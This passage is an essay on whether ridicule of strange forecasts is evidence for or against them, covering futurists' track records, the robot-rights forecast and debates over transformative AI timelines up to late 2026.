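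Part of the dispute is about what to compare a score with. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a report on an earlier scoring, argues that even 30 per cent would be much better than chance, because his predictions were not yes-or-no questions. This is right, since blind guesses at detailed predictions would hardly ever be correct. But it means that a percentage alone can't show whether a futurist is any good, because somebody who makes only very safe predictions can easily score higher than Kurzweil.

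None of these scorings recorded whether people laughed at the forecasts when they were new. The nearest substitute is a difficulty rating from Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy that scored predictions from the non-fiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb rated each prediction from 1 to 5, mainly by how far it departed from what was obvious or widely believed at the time. Karnofsky commissioned the work, and his *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as difficult and leaves out predictions that Arb found ambiguous.

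| Writer | All predictions that came true | Difficult predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44 per cent) | 10 of 21 (48 per cent) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47 per cent) | 14 of 24 (58 per cent) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32 per cent) | 1 of 17 (6 per cent) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44 per cent) | 25 of 62 (40 per cent) |

A reader who trusted Clarke more when he departed from conventional wisdom would have done slightly better, but doing the same with Heinlein would have turned out much worse. Across all three writers, it would have made little difference. There are few difficult predictions to judge by, and a surprising prediction isn't always a ridiculous one. The difficulty ratings are also debatable. Arb first rated Clarke's 1964 forecast about calling a friend anywhere on Earth as difficult, then lowered it to 3, "speculative but on trend". Karnofsky disagreed.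 If Arb was right, one of the most appealing examples of Dator's law was not very strange even in 1964.

### People who call the extreme outcome

Futurists sometimes cite one famous success that everybody else had thought impossible as a reason to believe their next idea. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) showed with a formal model that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Results from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts published by the Wall Street Journal were consistent with the model.

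The reason, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who go by instinct or overreact to a signal predict them often. Suppose that 3 of 50 careful forecasters and 15 of 50 reckless ones predict a crash for a given year, and the crash comes. Of the 18 people who were right, 15 are reckless. Fang warned that prizes for the best forecaster of the year might go to "a procession of cranks". Denrell made a similar point about entrepreneurs in Harvard Business Review's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), saying that a celebrated hit is likely to be one success among many failures.

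A critic on Daily Speculations complained that the Wall Street Journal data covered only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005. This weakens the field evidence, but the model and the experiments don't depend on it. Halperin and Mazlish used much more data, studying average economic forecasts from surveys in 89 countries, some going back to 1989. Unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low, however far ahead people were looking. But economists can judge what is normal from long records of growth and inflation, and an emerging issue has no such record. These studies give good reason to distrust a reputation built on one correct forecast, but they can't show that a strange idea about something new is wrong.

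### Better questions than whether people laughed

It is more useful to ask how a strange idea would come about. In an interview that Luu examined, the designer Buckminster Fuller predicted that we would send people by radio, because atoms have frequencies and so do radio waves. Once he has stated this mechanism, anyone can see that it depends on using the word "frequency" for both. A better mechanism has steps that people can check, and preferably each step is useful in itself. Evans, in *Not even wrong*, points out that the first Apple computer and the iPhone looked like impractical toys but had an obvious path to something more useful. However, he chose these examples in hindsight. Forecasters can also be right for the wrong reason, as when Clarke expected communications satellites to do what mobile phone masts mostly do now.

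The mechanism also has to fit what specialists already know. Sometimes this is a physical law such as the conservation of energy, but often it is more ordinary technical knowledge. Kurzweil expected computer performance to grow at an ever faster rate because he extended a curve. According to Luu, semiconductor engineers at the time generally expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual performance gains, and lecturers discussed this in undergraduate classes, so Kurzweil could have learned it by asking an engineer.

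Finally, a forecaster should say what early signs to expect, and by when. An emerging issue has few visible signs at the start, so their absence proves little then, but it becomes harder to excuse as the date approaches. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Luu put the actual gain in the United States at about 0.2 years per year, so it would have had to grow more than fivefold in a decade, and anyone could have checked the figures as they came out. Dator's campus forecast would have been just as easy to check, because if campuses were not going to last much beyond the 1990s, some large universities should have been selling their buildings by about 1997.

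## The argument from ridicule in debates about transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who expect it have heard for decades that it sounds like science fiction, and some reply that this is not an argument against it. The reply resembles Dator's law, though few people who make it mention Dator. Inayatullah did when he tried to explain why people had laughed at his essay on robot rights.

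### The rights of robots

*The rights of robots* (McNally and Inayatullah, 1988), the essay that brought the Hawaii courts' researchers so much ridicule, was a serious forecast in a peer-reviewed journal. McNally and Inayatullah saw a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, so between 2013 and 2038. They used the legal scholar Christopher Stone's definition of a legal right: a thing has rights if it can bring a legal action, the court must consider the injury to the thing itself, and the remedy is for its own benefit. When somebody smashes a robot and its owner collects the damages, the robot has no rights, just as a slave had none when his owner sued over a beating.

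McNally and Inayatullah also described how the change might happen, using legal categories borrowed from the scholar Sam Lehman-Wilzig. The law would treat robots first as products, then as dangerous animals, and later perhaps as slaves, children or agents acting for someone else. Lehman-Wilzig thought the move from product to animal was critical, because the law would then treat a machine as if it had something like a will. Manufacturers would have a motive to encourage this, since a company sued over an accident could argue that the robot had reprogrammed itself and should be held liable for the damage.

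Air Canada seems to have tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares. The British Columbia tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay the passenger.

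In *The Rights of Your Robots*, Inayatullah (1998) wrote that the essay, by then ten years old, was his most ridiculed piece. Pakistani colleagues mocked him for worrying about robots when they lacked human rights themselves. The futurist Hazel Henderson agreed to join an internet discussion group as long as nobody discussed the rights of robots. Inayatullah offered three possible explanations without choosing between them. Dator's law might explain the reaction, he wrote, since most academics were too timid to say anything bold about the future. People may instead have been angry at an unjust world in which technology would have rights and street children would not. Perhaps they also thought the supply of rights was fixed, so that robots could gain rights only if somebody else lost them.

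The two explanations predict different things. If people laughed because their values fitted older tools, as Dator's theory implies, the laughter should fade once they are used to talking machines. If they were angry about injustice, familiarity won't help much while street children still have no rights. The Pakistani colleagues' complaint fits the second explanation better, because they were objecting to his priorities, whatever they thought of the forecast. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk made a similar complaint in a 2020 conference paper subtitled "Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead", whose abstract appears in barnoldlaw (2025), *Robot Rights?*. But they also raised a philosophical objection, denying that robots are the kind of thing that could have rights at all.

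Many people now take the moral and legal status of AI seriously. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended considering a specific legal status for robots in the long run, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that opposes the idea. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* that we should think carefully beforehand if there is even a small chance of soon building AI with a reasonable claim to personhood. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare to protect. Others still find the subject silly. In *2020*, an article on robot rights, Gunkel recalls that the roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea "a bit of a fairy tale", and describes an "allergic reaction" among many engineers.

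None of this makes the forecast true. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, so legislators there took the idea seriously enough to forbid it. McNally and Inayatullah's forecast runs until 2038, but some of their others are easier to judge. They reported that engineers expected computers made of living "biochips" in the early 1990s, and these didn't arrive. They also thought judges would use computers to search for precedents, which is now routine and can't have sounded very strange in 1988.

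### The same argument without Dator

Dator discusses AI in a chapter of his book *Living Make-Belief*. According to the blogger Markwell's summary, Dator regards AI systems as humanity's children and thinks our current ideas about where they might take us are of very little use. He argues that the technology is still at an early stage, that it will change the values by which people judge it, and that the familiar stories of machines rising up came from writers who wanted attention or money. Many people find those stories ridiculous, but Dator doesn't count that in their favour. His own vision is "full unemployment", in which machines do the work and people share the abundance, and he warns readers to be sceptical about that too.

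Otherwise, Dator's name rarely seems to come up in debates about AI, though people often make the argument without citing him. In *Thinking About the Future*, part of a series for the magazine GOOD, Anissimov and Mijic complained that people reject the singularity without considering it because it sounds silly. (The singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines smarter than people change the world beyond recognition.) Like Alexander, they gave the example of people who reject evolution, which shows only that a true idea can sound silly.

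The rest of Anissimov and Mijic's article is more useful because it also criticises futurists. Futurists who want readers make exciting claims, such as that nanobots will make people immortal by 2040, and nobody records the claims or checks them later. Anissimov and Mijic wanted forecasters to give probabilities for a range of dates instead of naming a single year. A forecaster who does this has a much better answer to ridicule than the comparison with evolution, because other people can eventually score the forecasts.

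### "Wild" on every view

Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the scoring of the science fiction writers' predictions, was sceptical of the case for transformative AI for years, and says the single biggest reason was probably how wild it sounded. He writes in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that he now thinks there is a good chance that AI will set off an explosion of productivity by 2100, after which people or their digital descendants could spread through the galaxy. It would be an extraordinary coincidence to live just then.

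Karnofsky replies that the alternatives are strange too. If the same thing happened but took 500 years, or even 100,000, it would still appear in the same place on a chart 2,000 pixels wide showing the 13.8 billion years since the universe began, because each pixel would cover almost seven million years. Saying that it will never happen requires great confidence about the limits of technology, about what people will choose over a very long time, or about human extinction. Karnofsky gives such possibilities more than a 50 per cent chance in total, but says he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely.

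This is a good answer to anyone who says humanity cannot be living near the start of something so large. It doesn't help much with the question most people are asking, whether AI will transform society in their lifetimes. A delay of 500 years, which makes no difference on a chart of the galaxy, matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do this year. Karnofsky accepts that the slower view is less urgent for people alive now and leaves the argument about dates to later essays.

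In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the sceptic Michael Shermer wrote that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off whenever a prophet expects the biggest event in history during the prophet's own lifetime. He would have liked, for once, to hear somebody predict it for the year 7510. His suspicion has some basis, because a forecaster who hopes to escape death has a motive to bring the date forward. That is a reason to check the forecaster's dates carefully, but an enormous event has to happen in somebody's lifetime, and some of the people alive shortly before it will have good evidence that it is coming. Shermer himself estimated that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence.

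### Visitors in robes

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, thinks strangeness should count against an idea even when its supporters have persuaded you. In a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he imagined people in funny robes coming to your door to announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. You talk for an hour and can't fault their arguments. If you take the inside view and consider only those arguments, you should join them, but if you take the outside view and consider the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, you should conclude that they are a cult.

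Cegłowski was attacking the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an AI might rapidly improve itself and destroy humanity. He broke it into six premises, among them that minds arise from ordinary physics, that minds much smarter than ours are possible, and that an AI would want to improve itself. An argument with many premises can be weaker than it seems. If six premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a 26 per cent chance that all six were true. But Cegłowski found some of Bostrom's premises easy to accept, and they aren't independent. Even a 26 per cent chance that an AI would destroy humanity would be alarming.

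His more original complaint was that enthusiasts for AI risk gain more credibility the more outlandish their ideas are, because such ideas show that they have the courage to follow an argument to the end. If he was right, this is a serious problem for anyone who takes Dator's advice to expect ridicule. Members of a group that admires strange ideas can win praise from each other for being laughed at by outsiders, and an idea's popularity within the group is then poor evidence that it is true. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk nearly ten years later. His complaint about the enthusiasts has aged better than his claim that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment", which he limited to the technology of the time.

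Cegłowski's own opening example shows a weakness in the outside view. In 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. An outsider would have thought they sounded like a doomsday cult, but Cegłowski calls the concern legitimate, and the physicists settled it by calculation. He argues that they could do so because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds. That is a good reason to doubt confident claims about superintelligence, including confident claims that it is harmless, and it doesn't depend on how cult-like the people making them seem. At the end of the talk, published on Idle Words, he compares present knowledge of the mind to alchemy and says that modern physics would have sounded like "pure mysticism" to an alchemist.

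### Cheap early tests

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, defended laughing at strange ideas. On his blog Unenumerated in 2009, he wrote that people who automatically disbelieve such ideas save themselves from "chasing many red herrings". He suggested several checks for readers who wanted to find the actual flaw in a proposal, including asking why nobody has already done the easier version. For example, he asked why no communities live permanently on cruise ships if people are going to live permanently on platforms at sea. A commenter replied that one such community does exist, on a ship called The World.

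Szabo's most important check was whether futurists propose experiments that could prove them wrong soon and cheaply. He thought AI failed this check and called it "conveniently unfalsifiable." He argued that, since people can dream up an almost infinite number of unfalsifiable theories, the odds of any given one being true are about zero. That inference is doubtful. As a commenter objected, there is probably something wrong with estimating whether an idea is true by counting how many other ideas you can come up with. Many of those other ideas are also far less plausible than a thinking machine, since brains already think.

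He also thought that a futurist should be able to explain why someone who predicted much the same thing thirty years earlier was wrong. Many people made such early predictions about AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that hype about AI seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. It also found that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the early predictions were. So a forecaster has to account for real failures, but the record may be less embarrassing than people think.

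Szabo is scornful, but his view is closer to Dator's than Cegłowski's is. He thought playing with outlandish ideas could be very productive, because it sometimes leads to a modest idea that people can use immediately. He wanted to laugh at futurists who were falsely certain. Dator could agree with nearly all of this.

### What happened to the dismissals

By the 2020s people could easily test some forecasts about AI, as Szabo wanted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) exchanged arguments and gave probabilities. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students in the world. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that this would happen by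 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level, each scoring 35 points out of 42.

The superforecasters' logarithmic loss on this question was 3.77 and the experts' was 2.45, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, so the evidence of error doesn't rest on a single question. It is less clear that they erred because the idea seemed strange. They had spent months reading and arguing, so they probably misjudged the speed of progress, which someone who had never ridiculed AI could easily have done too.

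On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

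In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls telling Yudkowsky that he knew of no principle ruling out superhuman AI, but that it might well take thousands of years. He said his uncertainty was "in the exponent". He now says he was wrong not to think more seriously about AI transforming civilisation within a decade. He had not called the idea absurd, and his stated uncertainty could have led him to a different conclusion. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is equally likely to take 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000 gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, which is far too high to ignore.

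The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a different kind of objection in an essay from about 2017. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, so AI that could improve AI was a long way off. This was a good argument because everyone could see what evidence would defeat it, and that evidence now exists. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. This gave readers who had accepted Brooks's argument a reason to change their minds, which people who had simply found the idea of AI improving AI silly did not have.

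The record should also include forecasts that failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from this, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Adams put the doubling time for coal at about ten years. At that rate the world would now mine some 4,000 times as much as in 1904, but it mines roughly ten times as much. His contemporaries would have been right to reject the forecast, though asking where all the coal would come from would have been a better way to do so than ridicule. Adams could not have predicted computers from his coal figures, even if his date might seem oddly close to a reader in 2026.

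### The disagreement of November 2026

In 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress that people in policy often treated talk of human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy. By November 2026 some of the most prominent disagreements were about how fast AI would change things. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its contributors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only a 50 per cent chance of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

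On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects because they change more slowly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones.

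Someone who uses the absurdity heuristic will prefer the second position because it sounds more sensible, while someone who treats Dator's law as a test will prefer the first. Both would be ignoring the evidence. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so critics should ask how good the estimate is and whether the speed-up will continue. Kapoor and his colleagues rely on a claim about how quickly organisations change, which would be weakened if hospitals and government departments began to reorganise themselves around AI within months.

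Fisher and Severini argued that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend largely on assumptions about how technology changes over time, which technical expertise alone can't settle. That still seems right, and it explains why the same result can encourage both sides. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years. But the proof is about as verifiable as work can be, because a computer checked every line. It therefore shows much less about how well AI would run a hospital. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the change should appear first inside AI laboratories, and Kapoor and his colleagues could still be right about most other places for some years.
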